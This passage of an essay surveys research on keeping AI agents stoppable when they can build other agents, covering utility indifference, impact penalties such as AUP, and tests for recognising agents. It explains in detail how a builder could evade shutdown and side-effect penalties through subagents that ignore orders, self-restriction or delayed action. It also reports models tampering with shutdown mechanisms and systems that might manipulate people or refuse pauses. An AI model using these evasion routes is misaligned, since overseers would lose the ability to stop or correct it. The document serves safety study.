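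The simple combination without the correction would have done better here. An agent using it would write the stoppable software if it put the chance of a press above about one in a billion. But it would also try to talk the programmers out of pressing the button, which the correction was meant to prevent. The correction makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but this also makes it indifferent to what the machines do afterwards.

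If the stoppable software took no extra resources to build, the agent would have no preference between it and the unstoppable version. If it were also easier to test, the agent would choose it for that reason. An agent with utility indifference therefore reliably makes the agents it builds stoppable only when doing so is useful for some other purpose.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a tension between their fourth and fifth desiderata. An agent that maximized only U_N would save the 0.001 units, so an agent that behaves exactly like it until the shutdown button is pressed must save them too. Someone therefore has to decide how many resources an agent should use to keep its creations stoppable. Letting it use whatever it takes is a poor answer, because it might then use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

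A proper shutdown is also hard to define for an agent that has built things. Machinery that freezes instantly may endanger people nearby, but if the agent has to take down a half-finished building first, parts of the agent might keep running for days.

Utility indifference can give an agent a reason to build a device that presses the shutdown button. Suppose an agent gets 10 units if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and it can build a small arm that presses the button after tails. With the arm in place, no press means the coin landed heads. The agent's expected value given no press rises from 5 to 10, so it builds the arm. A research agent might similarly arrange to be shut down after every failed trial, and then rate its plans as if no trial could fail. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about causes might remove this incentive, but they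 expected the failure to pass on shutdown behaviour to be harder to fix.

### Counting subagents in the shutdown

One response is to define shutdown so that it includes whatever the agent has built. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variable S that equals 0 only when the AI system and all its subagents have shut down. An agent is *obedient* if a request to shut down always leads to S = 0. The agent in the construction example is not obedient, however it responds to the request, because its earlier choice of software made S = 0 impossible.

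Obedience does little good if people never request shutdown, so Carey and Everitt add two conditions. The agent must ensure that its overseer is *vigilant*, meaning that the overseer requests shutdown whenever the available information suggests that stopping would be better than continuing. The agent must also be *cautious*, so that shutting it down does no harm on average. Otherwise, it could protect itself by becoming indispensable. For example, if the charity's agent had put its helpers in charge of a hospital's life-support machines, the staff might never dare to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that the expected effect on people of an agent meeting all three conditions is at least neutral.

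These conditions help in judging an agent, but they do not show how to build one. They also permit some manipulation if enough good comes with it. For example, an agent that cures cancer could meet them while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power.

### Preparing for a press and for no press

In Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016), as Carey and Everitt explain it, the agent calculates what would happen if something outside its control decided whether the button was pressed. In a simple version, it adds its expected normal utility with the button fixed as unpressed to its expected shutdown utility with the button fixed as pressed. The unstoppable software then scores 100 − 1,000,000 = −999,900, and the stoppable software scores 99.999, so the agent writes the stoppable software. It has no incentive to influence the button because the calculation leaves out any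 influence it has.

According to Carey and Everitt, this method gives an agent a reason to avoid building incorrigible subagents. It doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed, so the staff might have a button that works on every helper and not know that they should press it. Adding the two values with equal weight also makes the agent prepare as if a press had a 50% chance of happening. To avoid a possible loss of a million units, it would give up the whole value of the project, even if a press was very unlikely. The programmers would have to choose the scale of U_S carefully.

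Another design divides the agent into two parts that must agree on each action. One part pursues U_N and assumes that nobody will press the button, while the other pursues U_S and assumes that somebody will. If they disagree, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. The U_S part vetoes the unstoppable software because doing nothing scores far better under U_S. It can accept the stoppable software, which scores no worse than doing nothing, but it would veto the whole project if the halted machines posed even a slight risk.

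This veto stops protecting people if the two parts give it up. Over several rounds, they might agree to build a successor that permanently serves whichever part is right about whether someone presses the button in the first round. Each part is certain that it is right, so both agree. If nobody presses the button in the first round, the successor pursues U_N from then on and may later remove the button. One possible fix is to have a separate part, with its own veto, for each time at which someone might first press the button, but the agent can then act only if all the parts agree.

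Elliott Thornley's approach changes the agent's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes the agent as comparing only histories of the same length, so it has no reason to give anything up to prolong its history by avoiding shutdown. If the agent were simply indifferent between early and late shutdown, a small bonus on either side would create a preference, but here it does not. Similarly, someone undecided between two very different jobs may remain undecided after one employer adds £100 to the salary.

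To apply this to uncertain outcomes, Thornley has the agent compare plans separately for each time at which the shutdown button might be pressed. The agent rejects a plan if another is at least as good for every such time and better for some. An agent following this rule would not use any resources to make its machines resist shutdown, because doing so would leave it worse off no matter when the button was pressed.

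This rule discourages an agent from building helpers that resist shutdown, but the construction example shows that it does not encourage the agent to build helpers that respond to shutdown. If the agent's score counts only normal utility before the press, and the agent pays for the software at the start, the unstoppable software scores 0.001 higher whenever the press comes, so the agent writes it, as in Theorem 6.

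*Corrigibility Transformation* criticises Thornley's approach for other reasons, including a possible loss of performance. The alternative it proposes meets four of the five desiderata and needs an extension to meet the one about built agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) doesn't discuss that desideratum. Omitting it is a reasonable way to make a hard problem manageable, but a solution to the rest of the problem would still leave the charity at risk if its agent could build other agents.

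### Corrigibility as the only goal

All these methods start with an agent that has some other goal and try to make it accept shutdown as well. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility the only goal, an idea Harms had developed earlier. The agent would aim to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. It would still do ordinary work, because ignoring an instruction would reduce the principal's power to correct it. But it would have no separate normal utility to gain by leaving a stop control out of an agent it built.

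Potham and Harms illustrate the behaviour they want with a story about a computer-chip factory. The principal tells an agent to build the factory and suggests that it copy itself to speed up the work. The agent resists at first, because a mistake in making a new agent could have unexpected consequences. When the principal insists, the agent checks that the principal understands the risks, then makes the copies carefully. It tests each one for general flaws and for corrigibility towards the principal, not towards itself.

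Paul Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would want corrigible helpers. Most agents would prefer helpers that share their own preferences, so a mistake in those preferences would pass from one generation to the next. A corrigible agent would prefer helpers that serve its overseer's preferences, even if the agent itself understood those preferences imperfectly. Each generation might then correct some of the last one's errors. Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself in this way.

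The reasoning is plausible for an agent that already has the right goal, but it is less clear what a nearly corrigible agent would do. If the agent had learned to value a principal who never complains, its tests might select copies that are good at preventing complaints. The factory story is an example of desired behaviour for a model to learn from, not an experimental result, so it gives no evidence about this. Potham and Harms list whether corrigibility survives self-modification among their long-term research questions.

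Existing models do not reliably accept even their own shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

An agent with this single goal would also be only as safe as its principal. In another of the examples, a principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that the act is irreversible and suggests an alternative, then obeys. If it had made a thousand corrigible copies, they would all obey such orders too.

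The problem of excessive checking could also return, since an agent that cares only about remaining correctable might test its copies indefinitely. In Potham and Harms's examples, the principal handles this by telling the agent when it is being too careful.

### A theorem about agents that start other agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a theorem that explicitly covers agents that start other agents. The agent's score has five parts, which in order of importance reward deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failure in any of the others. The best policy is to propose each action and wait for approval, so a person would have to approve each new agent.

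The theorem limits the probability that, over a given number of rounds, the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. It also requires every agent that this agent starts to be corrigible. Nayebi meets this requirement by defining the action of starting an agent so that the new agent gets the same five values. The theorem therefore assumes that corrigibility passes to built agents, whereas Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would give the builder a reason to pass it on. The inherited values, like the limits in a harness, cover only agents started in the approved way.

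The theorem is also hard to apply to long tasks. It discounts later rounds, and adjusting the weights of the five parts is enough to satisfy its conditions only if each round counts for less than a third as much as the one before. At that rate, a result ten rounds away has less than 1/59,000 of the weight of a result now. For agents that discount later rounds less, Nayebi relies on limiting the size of the rewards. The bound on failure also loosens quickly as the task gets longer. With a discount factor of about one third, ten rounds multiply the error term by roughly 29,500, so the guarantee is useful only if the agent's learned values are extremely accurate.

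If a new agent does not automatically inherit its builder's values, the builder could try to inspect it. But Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. He considers an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually halts. A program that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave could also determine whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

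A careful builder can still choose designs that are easy to check, and does not have to judge every possible agent. Nayebi also proves that inspection is feasible over a limited number of steps. But inspecting the first thousand steps would miss misbehavior on the next one, and the charity's agent might run for years. The published version of the work adds that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

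### Obeying the builder and obeying people

A more hopeful argument is that builders will want manageable helpers for their own reasons, because a subgoal is worth pursuing only as far as it serves the main goal. Suppose the charity's research agent starts a purchasing agent to buy reagents. The research agent needs the reagents for its experiments, so it does not want the purchasing agent to spend the whole budget, fill every freezer or keep ordering after the experiments change. It would prefer a helper that reports what it is doing, leaves other work alone and stops when told. If this argument is right, a competent builder would make its helpers fairly corrigible even if nobody asked it to.

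The argument gives a good reason to expect helpers that obey their builder, but the charity needs them to obey people. Their restraint extends only to things the builder cares about. For example, a purchasing agent might leave the research budget alone but still bribe a customs officer if the bribe did not endanger the research. If the research agent were resisting shutdown, an obedient purchasing agent would make matters worse by helping it.

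In the construction example, an agent that cared only about U_N might well give its machines a stop command for its own use, such as preventing collisions. Connecting that command to the programmers' button might take another 0.001 units, so the agent would not do it. It might even see the connection as a disadvantage, because people could then halt the machines at a bad moment.

A helper can also keep running after its builder accepts shutdown. Suppose the staff press the button and the research agent halts at once. The purchasing agent takes orders only from the research agent, so it continues with its last instruction. To prevent this, the research agent could pass the shutdown command on and wait for confirmation before it halts. But if each agent in a chain passes the command on 99% of the time, the command will get through five handovers only about 95% of the time. A builder can also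 leave out the instruction to pass the command on as easily as any other instruction.

The charity could avoid the chain by having every helper respond directly to the staff's button. If a thousand helpers each responded 99.9% of the time, an average of one would still be running after a press, so a way to cut off the helpers' computers and accounts would also help.

The argument from the builder's interests is weakest for the charity's planner, because it has no other work for the research agent to disrupt and will not be there to manage it. To be sure of a stop control, the charity would have to require one in its request, as with the spending limit. It could require every agent in the plan, including any that other agents build later, to stop within an hour of a shutdown command from the staff.

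But the plan would also meet this requirement if the staff never gave the command, so an agent that kept them from wanting to give it would score as well as one that stopped when told to. To fix this, the charity could borrow from causal indifference and have the planner test each plan as if the command came at a time that nothing in the plan could influence.

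## Side-effect penalties and the problem of subagents

A shutdown command helps only if the staff notice a problem in time. An *impact penalty* is a term in an agent's objective that lowers the score of actions with large side effects, whether or not anyone is watching. With this penalty, the charity's research agent should avoid emptying the bank account even if nobody thought to forbid it. Starting a powerful second agent seems like a very large side effect, so the charity might hope the penalty would discourage that too.

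### Attainable utility preservation

It is hard to measure side effects without first listing them all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed looking at what the agent could go on to achieve. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it can no longer make anything that needed the machine. If it takes over the factory, it can suddenly make much more. Both events change how well the robot could pursue goals unrelated to its task. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) therefore gives an agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing its own ability to achieve them:

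penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here s is the current situation, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It never has to pursue the goal in fact. The agent's reward for an action is then

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

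Suppose the research agent has two auxiliary goals, on which it could score 20 and 40 if it did nothing this turn. With an administrator's password, it could score 32 and 52. The penalty is 12 + 12 = 24, which is 0.4 after dividing by 60, the sum of the do-nothing scores. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, taking the password reduces the agent's reward by about 0.27. If the password adds only 0.2 to the reward for research, the agent doesn't take it. An order of reagents that changes the two scores to 19 and 41 reduces the reward by about 0.02.

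A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding when it expects the staff to switch it off. Hiding would let the agent keep abilities that it would otherwise lose, which counts as a gain, so there is reason to penalise gains too.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, with auxiliary goals chosen at random. Five such goals were enough to prevent side effects such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner, probably because an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many. The simplest version failed when the agent could disable its own off switch, because the formula compares acting now with waiting one turn, and an agent that waited could still disable the switch on the next turn. If staying switched on is the only auxiliary goal, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward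 for each turn of delay. At the experiments' setting of 0.996, the penalty should have been 250. One remedy is to use a model of the world to compare the results of acting and waiting several turns later.

### A robot that builds a robot

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a robot on a grid that earns 1 point, discounted by γ per turn, when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, which stands for something dangerous. The robot starts 8 moves from the red button, so its attainable value for that goal is γ⁸. In the first version, the penalty applies whenever this value rises above what it would have been if the robot had never moved, so the robot can avoid the penalty only by staying at least 8 moves from the red button.

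The short route to the blue button passes next to the red one. With γ = 0.9, the attainable value beside the red button is 0.9, compared with about 0.43 at the start. If the penalty is large enough, the robot takes a winding corridor instead and reaches the blue button after 28 turns.

The parts of a second robot are lying next to the first. Once assembled, this subagent can take the short way and reach the blue button in 9 turns. If assembly takes b turns, the reward is γ^(b + 9). Walking the long way earns γ²⁸, so building the subagent is better whenever b is below 19. With γ = 0.9 and 5 turns of building, the subagent plan earns 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, compared with 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05, for walking the long way.

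As the subagent passes the red button, it could step onto the button in one move. The penalty stays at zero because the formula measures only what the builder could do, and the builder is still 8 moves away.

The builder also has to avoid a penalty for assembling the subagent. Armstrong has it write the program first and attach the legs last. Under this program, the subagent does nothing until the builder is clearly not heading for the red button, then goes ahead within certain limits. The attainable value is a prediction of what would happen if the builder headed for the red button. In that case the subagent would do nothing, so switching it on doesn't change the prediction.

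An earlier post by Armstrong, *Appendix*, applies the same trick to a world where some squares permanently let a robot teleport. The penalty is meant to stop an agent from becoming powerful, and it keeps the builder two moves away from those squares. But it doesn't stop the builder's subagent from going straight to one, teleporting to the blue button and remaining able to teleport anywhere.

### Two baselines

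How far the subagent escapes the penalty depends on what the penalty compares the builder's situation with. The *inaction baseline*, used in the example of the two buttons, is a world in which the builder never acted. Turner and colleagues objected that a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, to make the world more like the one where it did nothing. They preferred the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing on that turn only.

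The stepwise baseline removes the reason to put the vase back, but it makes the problem of subagents worse. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so an agent that does nothing gets no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the builder can do nothing forever and avoid any penalty, whatever the subagent does. The builder only has to avoid a penalty while building the subagent, and in Armstrong's example it can do this by building one that waits two turns before doing as it likes.

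Under the inaction baseline, the subagent keeps some restrictions. If it headed for the red button, the builder's best way of getting a robot there would be to wait. The builder's attainable value would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached, and the builder would pay for it. So the subagent may pass the button but must not press it. Armstrong's overall results were:

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
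|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |
| Losses of the builder's power | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |
| Gains in the builder's power | Subagent escapes | Subagent mostly escapes |

The stepwise results have an exception when the penalty is also calculated over several future turns, on the assumption that the builder does nothing during them. The subagent then cannot tell this imagined future from the real one, in which the builder is also doing nothing, so it is about as restricted as under the inaction baseline.

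### Why the builder gives up control

Suppose the subagent is next to the red button and would obey if the builder shouted "go south". The builder could then get a robot onto the button in one turn, so its attainable value would jump to 0.9 and it would be penalized for the change. It avoids this penalty by building a subagent that ignores such orders. An AUP agent can therefore have a reason to make its subagents harder for it to control.

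The restriction also weakens when it passes to the subagent. The builder must not become *able* to press the red button, while the subagent only has to refrain from pressing it. In the charity's laboratory, a penalised research agent might avoid learning the bank account password. Its purchasing agent could hold the password without penalty, as long as it would not empty the account for its own purposes or on the research agent's orders.

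Penalising losses of power partly reverses the incentive created by penalising gains, because it favours an obedient subagent over a disobedient one. In another of Armstrong's examples, the red button is 15 moves away and the subagent has no legs, so the builder must give up its own legs to the subagent. The builder can then no longer reach the button, and its attainable value falls from about 0.21 to zero unless the subagent would go there when told to.

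AUP penalizes both gains and losses in the builder's ability to reach goals, so the subagent must obey just enough to keep that ability unchanged. If the builder could originally have reached the red button in 8 turns, the subagent must be ready to get there on command in exactly 8. Armstrong compares this to someone who carries little cash but has a bank card and can get more.

The builder could also evade the penalty without a second robot. If it could lock its own steering so that it couldn't turn, it could walk straight past the red button without ever being able to reach it. Armstrong concluded that an agent can evade any penalty based on its possible future actions by restricting those actions, and that a subagent is just a very flexible way to do this.

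It is also unclear whose power the charity should measure. Its planner can only print, so no plan changes what the planner could achieve. If the penalty covered the research agent, it might not cover that agent's helpers. If the penalty covered the staff, a plan that gave them an obedient and versatile agent would score worse than one whose agent pursued the cure and ignored them, because the obedient agent would let the staff achieve much more.

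### Turner's replies

One reader of Armstrong's post took the examples to show that simple penalties work only in simple worlds. The reader argued that people use a complex set of rules to judge responsibility, such as who is to blame when a child breaks a vase, and that a robust penalty might need similar detail. Turner replied that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports cautious behaviour both in small grids and in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. This is good evidence that AUP prevents ordinary side effects, but weaker evidence about subagents, since the robots in the 2019 experiments could only move or stand still and could not build one.

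Turner took the loophole seriously, however, and proposed a redesign three days after Armstrong's post. Agents seek power in order to achieve their own goals, so Turner dropped the auxiliary goals and penalised the agent for becoming better able to achieve its main one. The new penalty is

λ × max(G, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

G is how much more future reward the agent could get after acting than after doing nothing. V(s) is the most it can get from its current situation, and Q(s, ∅) is the most it can get if it first does nothing for a turn. Immediate reward does not count towards G, so the agent can collect what is already within reach without penalty. Dividing by V(s) − Q(s, ∅), the reward lost by wasting a turn, keeps the penalty significant even when the agent is already so capable that acting barely changes how much future reward it can get.

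A subagent that kept G at zero would have to limit the builder's ability to achieve its main goal, which seems to defeat the purpose of building the subagent. In a test with an off switch, an agent with the old penalty disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With the new penalty, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

Armstrong found a way around this version too. Suppose the builder programs the subagent to restrain the builder for one turn if the work finishes on schedule, but not if it finishes a turn late. The builder then loses one turn either way, to the restraint if it keeps working or to the delay if it pauses, so its prospects are the same. G is therefore zero, and continuing to build incurs no penalty. Once the subagent exists, the builder does nothing and again incurs no penalty. Turner basically agreed that an agent can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future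 actions at will, but expected a better design to solve the problem because earlier objections to AUP had proved fixable.

The redesign also drew objections unrelated to subagents. Victoria Krakovna, who had developed a related penalty, imagined an AI designing new viruses in a laboratory. She argued that the redesigned penalty would discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at its task, but would not discourage it from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked how anyone could optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who has to make paperclips for a month without upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a machine or find better steel, and what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more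 able to cure it. Turner agreed that these were good questions.

The question about cancer is especially awkward for the charity because nearly every useful experiment makes a cure easier to find. A strong penalty of this kind might stop the research, while a weak one might not restrict the agent at all. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna doubted that any impact measure could be useful without some information about what people value.

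### Could an agent really build one for free?

Armstrong's examples place robots in worlds designed to illustrate the problem, and he claimed only that an agent under AUP could probably build a suitable subagent. The agent has to finalize the subagent's program early, because being able to reprogram an almost finished machine would add to the agent's own power. If there are many auxiliary goals, the agent must also keep its attainable score on each one close to the baseline.

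One commentator on Armstrong's work suggested that subagents might even make the penalty stricter. If an agent can build helpers, the best way to pursue each auxiliary goal may be to build a simple helper for it. If the agent has only one set of parts, using them on a general-purpose subagent would then lower the score it could attain on every auxiliary goal, so the penalty would be high.

Armstrong answered such doubts by arguing that an intelligent subagent can satisfy many constraints that a simple machine could not. Almost anything useful incurs some penalty, so the builder only needs a subagent that incurs less than the other ways of doing the job.

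If an agent can start a helper with one command, as agents in current products can, the builder may not need any tricks. Suppose the research agent starts a helper to work on the cure. On the next turn it could still start another helper for any auxiliary goal, just as if it had done nothing. Its attainable scores hardly change unless the first helper gets in the way or uses up something scarce. Since AUP penalises changes in power, the penalty is then close to zero.

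### Recent work

Researchers have continued to use these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly because doing nothing then incurs no penalty, a property that Armstrong's builder exploits. One part of Nayebi's five-part score discourages irreversible effects, using a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs about its situation. Because new agents inherit the whole score, this part does not have to detect dangerous ones. *Corrigibility Transformation* penalises the creation of incorrigible agents directly, but assumes it is known which actions create them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents by replacing attainable scores with the judgements of several overseers, such as smaller models.

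*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own options, and suggests giving priority to avoiding harm to the people in its care instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI system that tries to increase people's power to achieve their own goals. This closes the loophole in Armstrong's example as long as the system predicts the loss of human power, because the loss counts equally whether the system or its subagent causes it. But the paper reports that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs and would sometimes refuse to let them pause it.

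## Recognising and forbidding plans that build agents

Instead of using penalties, the charity could tell its planner to reject any plan that creates an agent. The planner would then need to tell which of the things a plan would create are agents. Armstrong met this problem when he considered extending the penalty in his grid world to cover the subagent as well as its builder. The penalty would have to measure how quickly the subagent could reach the red button if it tried. The builder could also roll a boulder down the same corridor. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, because its momentum determines its path, but the subagent's program determines its path just as firmly, and both obey the laws of physics.

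### Three tests for an agent

One natural answer is that a robot would behave differently if the world were different, while a boulder would keep rolling. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a version of this answer into a formal test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

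The test is an experiment. Suppose a mouse usually finds cheese on its right and has learned to go right. The experimenter moves the cheese to the left, gives the mouse time to learn, and sees whether it now goes left. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops responding to the cheese's position when its movements no longer affect whether it gets the cheese. If it kept responding, it could not be moving in order to get the cheese.

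Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat by itself as an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat trained AI systems the same way. A policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent by itself, but the policy and its training process together are.

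Neither way of applying the test works for the charity. If the test includes the process of creation, almost anything designed for a purpose will count as an agent, even a carefully chosen list of experiments. If the test leaves that process out, a policy that runs a laboratory skilfully but has stopped learning may not count. The paperclip script in Veedrac's story is also hard to classify. The script never checks its results, so it would not adapt if the shops closed. The language model it calls would probably suggest something else, but only if the prompt mentioned the closures.

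Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A "device" follows rules that turn inputs into outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve a goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

G / (G + D),

where G is the probability that an agent would have behaved as the system did, averaged over possible goals, and D is the corresponding figure for devices. In one of their experiments, an object moved in circles for 25 steps, and the method favoured a device by more than 100 million to one. When the object went straight to a coloured balloon, the method favoured an agent by nearly 1,000 to one.

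A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paperclip script alone is a device, since a few lines of rules describe it completely. With the language model included, a full set of rules would need billions of numbers, while "get paperclips" takes two words, so the combination looks more like an agent. A company is also easier to predict from its aim of making a profit than from a complete account of its procedures. However, the result depends on how much behaviour the observer has seen. Armstrong's subagent would look like a device during its first two turns, when it does nothing.

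A measure of degree might suit the charity better than a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random. Each prediction is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 on average, and a random guess between two directions scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

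A thermostat that always switches correctly also scores 0.69 per reading, or about 6.9 after ten readings. A research agent that picks the single best of 1,000 experiments scores the same total, ln 1,000. A limit on the total score that ruled out research agents would therefore rule out thermostats too.

The score also depends on what the observer measures. The script and its model might score highly if the observer measures the number of paperclips. If the observer measures the text the model writes, the score is uninformative, because any system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can get the maximum score for "aiming" at its own output. A company pursuing market share might score poorly if the observer measures only profit. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a low score does not show that a system lacks goals.

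### Judging a program before it runs

All three tests need information about behaviour, but the charity has only a printed plan. To use the test from *Discovering Agents*, it would have to change the effects of the program's actions and see whether the program adapts. Orseau and colleagues' test requires a record of inputs and outputs, and MacDermott and colleagues' test requires running various policies in the environment.

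The planner could try to supply this information by simulating the program in many imaginary laboratories. Kenton and colleagues point out that experiments are easy to run in software, and they also use their test in thought experiments. But the answer would only be as good as the planner's model of the laboratory, and an adaptable executor was worth building because nobody could predict what it would meet there. The calculations may also be too large. MacDermott and colleagues expect theirs to become intractable in complicated environments, and the ideal version of the method in *Agents and Devices* considers every computable device, which no computer can do.

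Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, also limits what any checker can do, even in principle. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no checker can finish and give the right answer for every program. This applies to any definition of an agent that depends only on a program's behaviour. Nayebi's proof that no program can identify every violation of corrigibility is a result of the same kind.

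The theorem does not prevent anyone from checking a particular program. If a ten-line script switches on a freezer whenever the temperature rises above −70°C, anyone who reads it can see that it does nothing else. The charity could also use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and reject every program that gets this result. Or the charity could require the planner to prove that each program stays within certain limits. Finding the proof might be very hard, but a computer could check it easily, as Lean does with mathematical proofs.

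A checker like this would have to reject many harmless programs to avoid ever approving a dangerous one. These would probably include any harmless script that calls a language model on another company's computer, because the script's code reveals very little about what the model will reply. The charity would still have to decide what the proof should establish, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that decision.

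### Near substitutes

Even a good definition leaves gaps that a search may find. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a problem that Yudkowsky identified. If a ban removes the best option, the next best may be a very similar one that the ban just fails to cover. In the page's example, an AI that maximises human happiness plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise this, so it plans to use cocaine, and later a new drug that is not on their list. When they penalise the AI for forcibly giving anyone a psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate system to administer the heroin, since the penalty covers only what the AI does itself.

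The problem can arise without an agent. According to Arbital, it can occur in any search that keeps using the same criterion after a ban, if the options are too varied for anyone to list all the dangerous ones. In noughts and crosses, a ban on playing in the centre works because there are only eight other squares. The charity's planner has many more options to search. Suppose the charity bans autonomous AI, which had a 40% chance of producing a cure. The charity might then expect the planner to recommend the research organisation, which had a 39% chance. But a program that proposes every action to a clerk told to approve them all might have a 39.9% chance.

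Veedrac's story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* contains a similar case. The builder forbids the model to call itself, because that would make it an agent. The model immediately suggests getting another model and asking it to write the script.

Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties to an agent's utility function for deceiving people, blocking the shutdown button or building agents that have no button. They found this approach generally unsatisfactory, and compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. If the agent still has a reason to mislead its programmers, a penalty for deception only encourages it to look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They objected to running such a search at all, even if everyone expects it to fail.

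Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. The charity could allow only laboratory experiments, clinical trials, purchases from known suppliers and the hiring of staff. This excludes many strange plans that nobody would have thought to ban, but it may also exclude an unfamiliar idea needed to fight the disease. The permitted categories can also contain loopholes, since a plan could include hiring a programmer to start an agent.

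Another option is to have the system learn the rule from examples. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* imagines a cleaning robot whose owners forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. The post suggests the robot should infer that it must not break vases at all. The charity could similarly show its planner a hundred plans that people had rejected because they built agents, without needing a formal definition. The post's author later stopped agreeing with much of it, without explaining why. One commenter thought modern learning methods might help because they tend to find simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another pointed out that this fails when the wrong rule is the simpler one. "Reject plans that mention an AI agent" might fit all hundred examples, but a plan could get past this rule by calling the agent a laboratory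 scheduler.

### Whether imperfect filters help

A defender of the ban can reply that the charity's planner has no stake in the result. Soares and colleagues worried about an agent that wants something its programmers would prevent, but this planner loses nothing when a filter removes a plan from its list, so it has no reason to disguise the plan and try again. This answers the worry about deception well, provided that the planner does not choose its descriptions to make people accept its plans. It answers the problem of near substitutes less well, because a planner without any motive can still rank a near substitute first.

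Several imperfect filters may still work well together. Suppose the charity uses three, and each misses one agent-building plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one such plan in 1,000 will pass all three. But a stronger search gives the filters more chances to fail. If the planner finds 20 agent-building plans that score higher than the best plan without an agent, there is a 98% chance that the filters will catch all 20. If it finds 10,000, about ten will get through, and the planner will recommend the best of them.

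The filters may also share a weakness. If none can recognise an agent that runs on somebody else's computer, three filters are no better than one against that kind of plan. Human reviewers may notice what the software missed, and finding one suspicious step is easier than defining an agent.

### Rules on AI systems that create AI systems

Scientists and politicians have proposed restrictions of this kind for AI in general. The most relevant wording is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came from a meeting in Beijing that March. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among leading AI researchers. The statement proposes that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new AI systems "of similar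 or greater abilities". The statement is a recommendation with no legal force.

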